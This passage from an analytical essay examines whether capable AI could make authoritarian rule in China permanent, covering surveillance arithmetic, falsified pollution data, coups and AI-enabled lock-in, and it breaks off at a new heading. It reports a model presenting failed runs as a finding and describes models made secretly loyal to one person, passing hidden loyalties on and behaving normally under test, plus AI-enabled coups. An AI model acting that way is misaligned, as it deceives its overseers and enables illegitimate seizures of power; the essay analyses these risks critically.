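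The best models, wherever they come from, still have trouble with judgement. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for staff.

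The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. This kind of error would be especially dangerous in police work, where a model that made it would report a resident's broken phone as an attempt to hide.

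This limit is shrinking quickly. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch's tasks are also harder than much of a surveillance bureaucracy's daily work. A model that cannot plan a research project can still sort complaints by subject or summarise a court file. But deciding which of a million people threatens the government is closer to the open-ended work that models still fail at.

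### One thousand organisers in a million people

When opponents are rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags more innocent people than opponents, but a much better one might not. Imagine a city of one million in which 1,000 people are organising opposition. A detector with 99 per cent sensitivity flags 990 of the organisers. Its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves unflagged.

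| Specificity | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use the same reasoning in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to argue that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people for ten real threats and falsely flags thousands. A ruler who raises the threshold for flagging people angers fewer innocent people but misses more opponents. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events".

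They are right that some trade-off will always remain, but it can become small enough for a dictator to tolerate. Their example holds accuracy at 99 per cent, which better AI might improve. In the city with 1,000 organisers, cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of 100 would make a mostly wrong list of suspects mostly right. The rarity of the target still matters a great deal. With only ten organisers in the city, even 99.99 per cent specificity would produce about 100 false alarms for ten correct flags.

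A government could also use a cheap model to read everyone's messages, then have a stronger one review the 10,980 people flagged at 99 per cent specificity before acting. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid for their agents, the second review would cost between $11,000 and $44,000. If it kept 95 per cent of the organisers and cleared 95 per cent of the others, about 940 organisers and 500 other people would remain, so about 65 per cent of the people on the list would be organisers.

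That figure assumes that the two reviews make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same messages. Suppose half of the innocent people on the list would look guilty to anyone reading their messages, perhaps because they arrange hiking trips in private groups and joke about officials. The second review would leave more than 5,200 innocent people on the list, and only 15 per cent of those still flagged would be guilty. A second review helps most when it uses new evidence, such as where the group went on the day of the supposed meeting, but the state can get that evidence only if it has joined its records.

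Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human checks to create a bottleneck. At two hours a file, the 10,980 files would keep 11 officers busy for a year, and an AI review could take over most of that work. Human checks are also not always a strong safeguard. Sania and colleagues found that human oversight had little effect in some of the systems they studied because users did not comply with it.

Nobody has shown that a detector of political organisers can reach 99.99 per cent specificity, and doing so would be hard. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 10,000, a government would have to run it on about 30,000 innocent people without a single false alarm. Investigators could perhaps find that many people they know are not organisers, since they can check whether somebody called a meeting or raised money. Testing a detector of private disloyalty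 would be harder, because they would need 30,000 people they already knew to be privately loyal.

### Opinions that leave no record

The same gap affects training, because people who keep their doubts to themselves never appear among the known cases a model learns from. People who fear punishment also change what they write, which leaves a model less to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this broader difficulty the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

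Yang tested this with data on Chinese censorship. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the results. AI censored less accurately where there had been more prior censorship and repression. The loss was greater in a crisis, when people revealed what they really thought and the government most needed the tool to work. More data did not easily solve the problem, although material from freer countries helped. Law doubts that such material helps much, because people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded phrases that are rare elsewhere. In 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor.

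These findings probably apply less to today's models than to the ones Yang tested. Current language models have learned from a vast amount of uncensored writing and can often work out a new pun from context. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to keep inventing signals faster than a government can retrain its software, but a general model may not need retraining for every new phrase. A coded phrase also has to be clear enough for strangers to understand if it is to bring them together. I expect this limit to keep weakening for opinions that people do express, however indirectly.

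Better software does not help in the same way with opinions that people never express. A government could add confessions to the data used to train a detector, but frightened people confess to opinions they never held. If the police then counted everyone the detector flagged as a confirmed case, its mistakes would become training data for the next version.

A state could try to collect the missing evidence by having AI interview people, since AI can conduct far more interviews than human officials can. People may also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a colleague. Anthropic published transcripts of 125 AI-led interviews with scientists about their work, with some details removed to protect them. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agents still identified at least nine of the scientists. But those scientists had little reason to lie about how they used AI. A Chinese official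 who knows that the Party can read the conversation has a strong reason to give a loyal answer, whether a person or a machine asks the question.

AI has removed some of the technical limits on social credit more fully than others. Incompatible file formats and the cost of reading text are largely no longer obstacles. Matching data to individuals is nearly solved for official records and for people who write a great deal, and models are getting better at the judgement that investigations need. But even a stronger model could not analyse cash payments, conversations at home or unspoken doubts that have not been recorded.

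Opponents who avoid communicating to stay out of the government's files cannot organise a movement. A government that reliably found organisers could therefore leave most silent doubters alone. Ignoring silent doubters among senior officials would be riskier, because one of them may eventually take charge.

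## Whether capable AI would remove the bureaucratic limits

A language model can convert an agency's files into any format, but the agency has to hand them over, and the files have to be accurate for the result to be useful. Officials often have reasons to withhold or falsify records. Residents hide opinions that could get them punished, and they earn points by doing whatever is easy to count. AI can remove these obstacles only if it changes what people gain by lying or keeping quiet.

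### Automatic air monitors

China has already tried to stop local officials from falsifying air pollution readings. City environmental bureaus used to collect the readings themselves and send them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Officials had good reason to do this, because their promotion depended on economic growth as well as clean air, and closing factories would have hurt growth.

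By the end of 2014 the central government had connected air pollution monitors in 367 cities to a network that sends it readings in real time and publishes them every hour. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) used the change to measure how much officials had understated pollution. It compared reported levels of PM10 (dust and other particles up to ten micrometres across) at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated its stations. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, so new equipment could not explain a sudden jump in reported levels.

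Reported PM10 rose immediately after automation by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the post-automation average. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not become dirtier. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could test individually, 33 showed clear signs of underreporting. Underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Reported levels of two other pollutants changed little or not at all. Officials had less reason to falsify those, because the central government judged officials by an index that PM10 nearly always determined.

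The network did this without advanced AI by taking the reporting away from local officials and using statistical checks, such as an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. But the cities still ran the stations, and some officials began to tamper with the air around the sensors. They sprayed water nearby, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

In 2016 the environment ministry handed the air-monitoring stations to six private companies, which the ministry chose and paid directly. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began giving other government contracts to whichever company ran their monitors. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, against a base rate of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a company won a contract, its stations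 in that city reported cleaner air, but satellites showed no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement from the reform.

That estimate is rough. Lin Yang (2026), in comments on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, points out that a city might hire the same company simply because it is convenient. Factories might also have moved a few kilometres away from a station, which would lower its readings without showing up in coarse satellite data. Even if the cities were cheating, they now had to award a contract to do it. But collusion certainly happened in some places. In Linfen in 2018, people blocked the sampling inlets and sprayed the sensors, which cut the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the company that ran the stations.

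AI would make this kind of cheating easier to find. Lin Yang suggests looking for missing data, sudden drops at night and malfunctions that coincide with heavy pollution. Fisman and colleagues found the suspicious contracts in the finance ministry's own procurement database. Today it takes a team of researchers to examine one programme, but a government with capable AI could run such checks on every city all the time. Someone would still have to go to the station and remove the gauze, and a senior official would have to be willing to punish the mayor.

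### Conduct that needs a witness

Yu and Creemers write that the Chinese government hopes automation will reduce corruption by giving local officials less discretion. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts says that a government that uses machines to watch people depends less on human watchers, who may have aims of their own.

Automated recording works for conduct that leaves a physical trace. A camera can record a driver running a red light, a payment system can record a transfer, and a phone network can record someone's location. These systems have no social ties to the people they record, unlike the village recorder in Jiakuang Majia, who lived among the people being scored and had not deducted a point from anyone in a year.

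Much of the behavior that the points systems reward or punish is harder to detect with sensors. A phone's location can confirm that a volunteer went to a care home, but not that the volunteer did anything useful there. Nobody can establish that a son neglects his mother without knowing what she needs and what he has promised to do. AI can detect more of this behavior by interpreting what sensors record. For example, a model could probably rate clerks for rudeness using recordings from a government service counter, whereas today someone has to complain. Doing the same for family life would require microphones in people's homes.

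A more basic difference between political loyalty and dust is that no second instrument measures loyalty. Greenstone and colleagues could tell that officials had lied because satellites measured the same air independently. The network could also treat a disagreement between neighbouring stations as a warning sign, but this check wouldn't work for people, who may honestly hold different opinions from their neighbours.

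Where people still supply the information, a model processes whatever they enter. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to underreport incidents when superiors demand stability and to exaggerate threats when superiors demand vigilance. They add that companies selling surveillance software have reason to overstate its reliability. A leader may trust the resulting figures on a screen more than a handwritten report from the same official.

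### Going around an agency

AI reduces the work of sharing data, but an agency that shares its records still gives up some of its power, because other offices no longer depend on it for access. AI may also make agencies more afraid of being blamed for mistakes, since a model could quickly search all their shared records for errors.

A determined central government could get much of the data without the agencies' help. A few companies hold most records of payments, messages and phone locations, and the law already obliges them to cooperate with the police in particular cases. The government could replace case-by-case requests with permanent access to these records. It would then know where people go and whom they pay, regardless of what the local police chose to upload.

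The centre could not collect official decisions this way, because a tax penalty or a criminal conviction does not exist until an official or a judge issues it. But it could require officials to work inside a central system, so that it held the records from the start. The court blacklist comes close to this. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* attributes the list's survival largely to its management by a single institution with a clear remit, the Supreme People's Court.

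Another way to get around local interests is to change whom an agency answers to. In 2016 China began moving environmental enforcement from county governments to the cities above them. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?* finds that the change, which did not give inspectors more resources, could reduce air pollution, probably because it freed them from powerful local interests.

Going around local agencies is expensive, and it gives cities new people to influence. The automatic air network was expected to cost more than two billion yuan, about $290 million, and it measures only a handful of pollutants. Partly because the central government lacked the professional staff to run almost 1,500 stations, it hired companies, which cities later won over.

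Capable AI could do much of the desk work that agencies lack the staff for. This may be its most important effect on the bureaucracy. An agency can resist the centre partly because nobody else can do its job. If AI could handle most of the tax office's audits or the housing department's permits, the centre could credibly threaten to take that work away, and the agency would have less bargaining power. Today's models still make too many mistakes to work without supervision, so this argument depends on stronger ones. It also depends on the leadership being willing to fight its own ministries over social credit, a fight it has avoided for more than a decade.

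### What frightened people show their ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a problem for dictators in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they say what they think, and the less the ruler knows about threats. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces this problem with the case of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who addressed a crowd that Party officials had assembled in Bucharest in late 1989. Crowds there had cheered him before, but this time people jeered. He was visibly shocked, and he was dead within four days.

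Gehlbach and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. A popular ruler always sees signs of support. An unpopular one sees them only if people falsify their preferences, which happens more often as repression increases. After seeing a cheering crowd, the ruler can work out:

chance of being popular = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the chance that the ruler was popular to begin with, and q is the chance that people cheer for a ruler they dislike. If p is 40 per cent and q is 10 per cent, as in a mild regime, cheering raises the ruler's estimate of the chance that he is popular to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 per cent, the estimate rises only to 43 per cent, so the cheering is almost worthless as evidence.

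A harsh ruler may manage without the evidence, however. In the model, repressive regimes can also mobilise their security forces more cheaply because they already have them on the payroll. A very repressive ruler mobilises every time, whether or not there is a threat. The ruler most at risk is moderately repressive and gambles that their apparent support is real. If AI made crackdowns cheaper, more rulers could act without knowing what people think. The model makes the large assumption that a crackdown always succeeds, but it shows that ignorance alone need not bring down a dictatorship.

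A dictator can still make bad decisions out of ignorance. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for the dictator, who then chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make this worse. Democracies learn about failed policies from voters, journalists and protesters. An autocracy has few such checks, so a machine learning system built around the leader's beliefs may return those beliefs as if they were findings.

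Suppose opponents of the government are equally common in two districts, but the police have searched the first one harder and have 60 recorded cases there against 40 in the second. A model assigns 100 officers in proportion to the records, and each officer finds one opponent. The records now show 120 cases and 80. The police have twice as much data, all of it supporting the mistaken belief that the first district is more dangerous. They could discover the mistake by sending some officers to randomly chosen districts, but someone would have to be willing to question the belief.

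The real cases in Farrell and colleagues' essay support their argument less well. Local authorities in Wuhan punished a doctor who warned of a new virus, and did not use the online system China had built for reporting outbreaks. During Xi Jinping's campaign against poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. In both cases people misled their superiors, and machine learning was not the cause. If hospital laboratories had sent their results to Beijing automatically, as the air monitors do, the central government might have learned about the virus sooner. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) says the essay's arguments are best described as "plausibility claims".

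He considers Eddie Yang's research on how repression spoils the data for censorship models to be better evidence. Yang, who originally called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the AI's accuracy. But Yang tested how well AI recognises forbidden speech, which is a somewhat different task from telling a ruler how many people are unhappy.

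### Behaviour and private messages

Yuval Harari, a historian whose view Farrell disputes, expects surveillance to solve the ruler's information problem, because governments will collect so much data on what people say and do that they can use machine learning to work out what people want. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) similarly describes surveillance as a way to make repression and the buying of support more precise and cheaper. Someone who praises the Party in public may complain to a spouse, move savings abroad or look up how to emigrate. Moving savings just to mislead the police would be costly, so such behaviour is probably better evidence of what a person thinks than public praise.

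This reply is strongest when the ruler wants to know about the public as a whole. Errors that would ruin a list of suspects matter less in an estimate of overall discontent, because the government can correct for them. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of discontented people and wrongly flags 20 per cent of contented ones. If it flags 38 per cent of a city, the government can calculate that 30 per cent of residents are discontented:

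(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

But the correction works only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose the police make some arrests, people become more careful, and the model now detects only 40 per cent of the discontented. It will flag 26 per cent of the city, and the same calculation will put discontent at 10 per cent, so the arrests will appear to have reduced discontent even though it has not fallen.

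Gehlbach and colleagues assume that in a repressive country even old friends may censor themselves in private conversation. They are more likely to do so if they know that AI reads their messages. Farrell mentions that authoritarian governments can also learn what people think from confidential opinion polls and petitions, but AI could make these less reliable too. Respondents have less reason to believe that a survey is anonymous when software can identify people by what they write, and cities that deduct points for petitioning already discourage people from reporting problems.

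Censorship also affects the AI that officials might use to study public opinion. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that DeepSeek erased her whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. Roberts found that the same model refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it to analyse certain Chinese legal documents. Government analysts could remove some of these restrictions, since anyone can modify a downloadable model, but an official would need some courage to build a tool that measures how unpopular the leader is.

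Pan also gives a reason why poor information may not restrain the police. She argues that Chinese officials accept many wrongful detentions to avoid missing a single threat. She thinks the public tolerates this as long as few people suffer from it, but many did during the 2022 lockdowns.

### Points and unpredictable judges

People who know what a score measures can raise it without improving what it is meant to represent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It can happen without anyone falsifying a reading, as it did with China's water monitors. A station on a river detects only pollution that comes from upstream. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, local officials therefore had reason to be strict with factories just upstream of a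 station and to neglect those downstream. The upstream factories became much less productive, while those downstream went on polluting.

People and companies can also manipulate their scores. A sceptical official in Meritown can volunteer for the required hours, and some new scores may be even easier to manipulate. The China Story reports that regulators testing a risk index for companies have used social media comments about a firm, which its competitors can write. In other trials, having a young legal representative raises a company's risk rating, so the company could lower it by appointing someone older.

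An AI judge that considered a person's whole record would be harder to game than a table of points. It could notice that a volunteer's phone had stayed at home, or that all of someone's good deeds took place in the month before a promotion. Nobody could look up in advance what a particular act would earn. But a judge that people cannot predict may also be worse at changing their behaviour. A penalty deters an act only to the extent that avoiding the act reduces the risk of being punished:

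deterrent = penalty × (chance of penalty after the act − chance of penalty without it)

If the fine for littering is 100 yuan, and litterers have a 50 per cent chance of paying it while everyone else has a 1 per cent chance, littering adds 49 yuan to a person's expected fine. If an opaque AI judge fines 20 per cent of people who did not litter, this deterrent falls to 30 yuan. If residents cannot tell that the fine has anything to do with littering, it does not deter littering at all.

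Vague rules are useful for political control because someone who does not know which remark is dangerous may avoid politics altogether. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a vague threat of surveillance makes people censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor. They also think this obedience is fragile, because people learn from arbitrary punishments that following the rules will not protect them. Self-censorship also deprives the ruler of evidence that would show whether people are content or only afraid.

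A government that mainly wants people to obey ordinary laws could keep the rules clear and make inspections unpredictable. Chinese regulators are moving in this direction with companies, using a risk index that affects how many random inspections a firm receives but carries no formal punishment. AI would make random checks cheaper wherever an inspector can establish what happened. Random checks would not help catch an official who only pretends to be loyal, because the inspector has nothing to check the official's behavior against.

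### What still takes a political decision

AI can do more by itself about false reporting than about the other limits that come from people's incentives, but only when the reported conduct leaves more than one record. It can compare a city's pollution readings with satellite data, or a volunteer's claimed hours with their phone's location, cheaply enough to check everyone. Even then, the central government has to want accurate figures and act on them when they embarrass its own officials.

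Even with capable AI, China's leaders would have to decide to take records from an agency that wants to keep them. They made that decision for policing in Xinjiang and for the health codes, before today's language models existed. AI would make it easier to repeat, because the central government would need fewer people to replace an agency that refused to cooperate. Agencies' ability to withhold records is the bureaucratic limit that could disappear most suddenly.

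With capable AI, a ruler would probably know even less about what people privately think. Better surveillance gives people more reason to hide their opinions, and a government that has punished everyone who spoke openly has few ways to check its estimates of public opinion. Such a government could be surprised by a revolt, as Ceaușescu was, and its survival would then depend on whether its forces obeyed orders.

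## Armed force, rival elites and succession

Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule ended when the Romanian army stopped obeying him. The political scientist Milan Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that Ceaușescu first offered the jeering crowd higher salaries and then ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and soldiers soon tried and shot him. Social credit could not have saved him, because its blacklists and points systems give a ruler no troops, and it has no role in deciding who rules next. It therefore contributes almost nothing to the last two requirements of durable control, which are commanding force without human cooperation and surviving rivals and succession.

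### How dictators lose power

Few dictators fall the way Ceaușescu did. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or an accepted procedure such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
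| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders came from the ruler's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Svolik calls all these removals coups, even when soldiers did not lead them, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a study of coups, reports a similar share from a dataset that is not limited to dictatorships. Coups removed 246 of the 374 leaders who left office irregularly (66 per cent).

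Both figures leave out rulers who died in office or left according to the rules. Of all autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, coups removed about a third and nonviolent mass protests 7 per cent, according to figures cited in *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018).

Coups have also become less common. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 per cent in the last decade of the data. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Those years include the Arab uprisings, so the final figure may not reflect a long-term trend.

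Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the change partly to the decline of military regimes and partly to social media, which make large protests easier to organise. Preventing protests is probably worth more to a dictator now than in 1970, so tools for controlling the public matter more than Svolik's totals suggest.

A ruler's fall often leaves the regime standing. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. But the risk adds up. A regime with average odds would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving five changes of leader:

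0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.05

The Chinese Communist Party has survived every change of leader since 1949, so its odds of surviving future ones are probably better than average. But Deng Xiaoping kept the Party in power while dismantling much of what Mao had built. A permanent dictatorship would have to prevent that kind of change as well as the fall of the regime.

### Rivals with good scores

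The people best placed to remove a dictator are unlikely to have poor social credit records. A system aimed at debtors and litterers would not have helped Khrushchev detect the plot by Brezhnev and others to remove him.

Svolik explains that rulers and their allies find it hard to trust each other because no court or other independent authority can make a dictator keep a promise to share power. The allies' only protection is to threaten to remove him, and they can't be sure that an attempt would succeed. He can exploit their hesitation by taking a little more power at a time. If they let this happen often enough, they can no longer stop him. Stalin, who began as the first among equals, is one of the few dictators to have reached this position.

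China's leaders tried to prevent a repeat of Mao's rule with regular meetings, retirement ages and a limit of two five-year terms for top government posts. Svolik argues that these rules held under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because neither man was much stronger than his colleagues. Such rules help a leader's allies notice a grab for power, but the allies must also be strong enough to punish it. In 2018, six years after Svolik's book came out, China abolished the term limit for its president.

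A ruler who has overpowered his colleagues has less to fear from a coup. According to Svolik, such rulers usually lose power in some other way: Stalin had a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. Surveillance of the public would help this kind of ruler most, since the public is one of the few remaining dangers.

Scoring officials, as Meritown does, adds a little to a ruler's control over the elite, because it raises the penalty for open disobedience and gives superiors grounds to block an official's career. But a general planning a coup has a strong incentive to keep a clean record until he acts, so his score is unlikely to expose him.

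AI that read officials' messages and tracked their movements would be a more serious tool against plots. Plotters have to coordinate, which leaves more evidence than private doubt does. Software might detect that three commanders with no official business together had met four times in a month. However, a coup needs only a handful of people, and they can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home.

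Someone would also have to run this surveillance, and that person could become a threat to the ruler. Svolik describes the same problem with armies. Soldiers armed to suppress the opposition can also turn on the government, so a ruler who depends on them to survive has to give them money and influence. A security chief with access to every official's private messages could protect friends, blackmail rivals and tell the ruler only what was convenient. AI could replace the chief's analysts, but whoever controlled the AI would still have this power.

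### Soldiers who can refuse

Croissant and colleagues reviewed 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns against dictators between 1946 and 2014 that demanded a change of regime or leader. In 40 of these, the police and other security forces had failed to contain the protests, and the ruler's survival depended on the army. The table shows how the army first responded in those 40 cases and how many rulers lost power within a year.

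| Army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 |
| Stayed in barracks or supported the protesters | 15 | 13 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

The army would not defend the ruler in 21 cases, just over half, and only two of those rulers lasted another year. In the 19 cases where the army attacked the protesters, seven rulers survived. China in 1989 is one of those seven cases. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers mixing with the demonstrators, but no whole unit changed sides, and troops killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around Tiananmen Square.

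These figures do not prove that an army's refusal to obey causes a ruler's fall. Generals may abandon a ruler because they can see that he will fall anyway. But if commanders could not refuse, protesters would still have one fewer way to win.

A simple calculation illustrates Amodei's point about drone armies. Suppose that a ruler needs ten commanders to obey, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only 35 per cent:

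0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Human commanders watch one another, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together. A crackdown using drones would depend on one person's decision and on whether the machines worked.

Some dictators already seek this reliability by choosing human security forces personally tied to them. In a summary of their data for *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, Chin, Song and Wright argue that such forces are more likely to repress protests and that people are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising against a dictator who has them. A machine army that obeyed one person could have a similar effect. If people knew it would fire, fewer would protest, and the ruler might seldom have to use it.

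An obedient army would still not be enough to keep a ruler in power. In 12 of the 19 cases of large-scale violence, the ruler fell, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, but Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the Politburo then pushed him out. Even if drones had replaced the soldiers, Gomułka would still have needed the Politburo's support.

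### AI that obeys one person

A ruler who could replace officials as well as soldiers with AI would not need colleagues like Gomułka's. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a single person or a small group seize power. It assumes the AI surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

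The simplest method is to build AI that openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines a government that hurriedly buys military robots because a rival power threatens it. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not specify which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some robots carry it out.

In China the more important ambiguity would be who speaks for the Party. Mao insisted that the Party must command the gun, and nobody in the leadership disputes this today. But the sharing of power that remains when a machine obeys a committee of leaders could end if it obeyed the top leader personally. Senior officials who would never object to a more obedient army might object strongly to giving the top leader that personal control.

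A second danger is that the head of an AI company could tell the firm's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including models that the army later buys. These models would behave normally in tests and follow their hidden instructions only when he ordered a coup. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their real goals, but Forethought says the models' deception is basic and easy to discover.

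Hidden loyalties in military software can threaten a dictator as well as help him. A Chinese leader who replaced his generals with software would have to trust the engineers who wrote it, the company that supplied it and the officials who checked it. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers so that no single developer can corrupt the whole force. A dictator could follow this advice, but he would then have more suppliers to watch.

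Finally, a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines. If most of those machines ran similar software, a few flaws might let the plotters disable or capture many of them. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene. A small robot guard in the capital might therefore protect a ruler from a coup long before robots could police the whole country.

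Together, these possibilities could meet the last two requirements of durable control. Forethought points out that someone who seized power with human help could later replace those helpers, including the closest allies, with AI. Insiders, who removed most of the dictators in Svolik's data, would then have no troops or offices to use against the ruler.

Forethought illustrates its argument with invented scenarios because no country has an army of this kind. Its strongest evidence is the many past coups and crackdowns that depended on whether soldiers cooperated. Its assumption that AI will replace nearly all of these people is weaker. Partial replacement would give a ruler some of the benefit, but anyone still doing an essential job could refuse to do it.

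### Goals that outlast the ruler

Most dictators lose power before old age would end their rule. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that abolishing ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Abolishing ageing would matter much more to a ruler who was already safe from rivals, as Stalin was.

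Some dictatorships have managed succession without AI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 76 years, by 80,000 Hours' count, and has twice passed power from father to son. But each heir could have changed course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove this uncertainty by keeping an institution committed to the same goals for millions of years.

The institution first has to preserve its goals. A written constitution does this badly because it cannot cover every new situation, and once its authors die, nobody can ask them what they would have wanted. An AI trained on a detailed record of a ruler's opinions could answer such questions after the ruler's death. Because the AI is digital data, the institution could copy it exactly and correct damaged copies.

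The simplest method of error correction is to keep several copies and accept whatever most of them say. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of storing a particular bit wrongly, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one in 3,400, or about one in 100,000 with five copies. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to store them in many places.

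Next, AI has to take over every task that the institution needs to survive. Human staff always have other goals, such as status or safety, and they grow old. AI systems would not have these problems if developers could make them pursue the intended goals. Researchers call this alignment, and nobody has solved it. Forethought expects that an adequate solution is possible with enough time and effort. It suggests that developers could test AI in simulated crises and perhaps learn to read its thoughts directly.

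The institution then has to check for drift in its AI's goals. A stored copy of the original AI would not change, but the working copies would have to learn about the world, and what they learned might alter their goals. The institution could reset the copies that did routine work. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief them in different ways and take a majority vote. Voting would remove random changes, but not a flaw that led every copy to the same mistake. If some kinds of information kept causing trouble, the institution could stop its AI from seeing them, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

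Finally, the dictatorship has to survive disasters and enemies. Copies around the world would protect it from local accidents, and energy sources that don't depend on the sun would keep it running through years of darkness after a huge volcanic eruption or asteroid impact. It would watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

The argument makes large assumptions. AI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and someone must solve alignment. The last step also requires the institution to already have military and economic power that nobody can challenge. Forethought considers the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but is less sure about alignment and drift. It claims only that such an institution is feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to build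 one.

The third step would be much harder for a dictatorship in one country than for a world government. The safest way to prevent drift is to stop learning, which would leave the country facing the dilemma Caplan described for isolated regimes. Nuclear weapons might protect a backward dictatorship from invasion, as they may protect North Korea, but its AI would still have to keep up with foreign hackers.

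Succession is another difficulty, because an heir who can give the AI new orders can also reform the country. To prevent that, the ruler would have to deny the heir this power. The elite would then have to accept that the software would have authority over all of them after the ruler's death, which they would probably do only if it already controlled the weapons.

A ruler could settle all this in stages. Forethought suggests that a government could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its security to centuries. Early measures might look like ordinary precautions, and the ruler could decide later which goals to make permanent.

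### Machines that disobey

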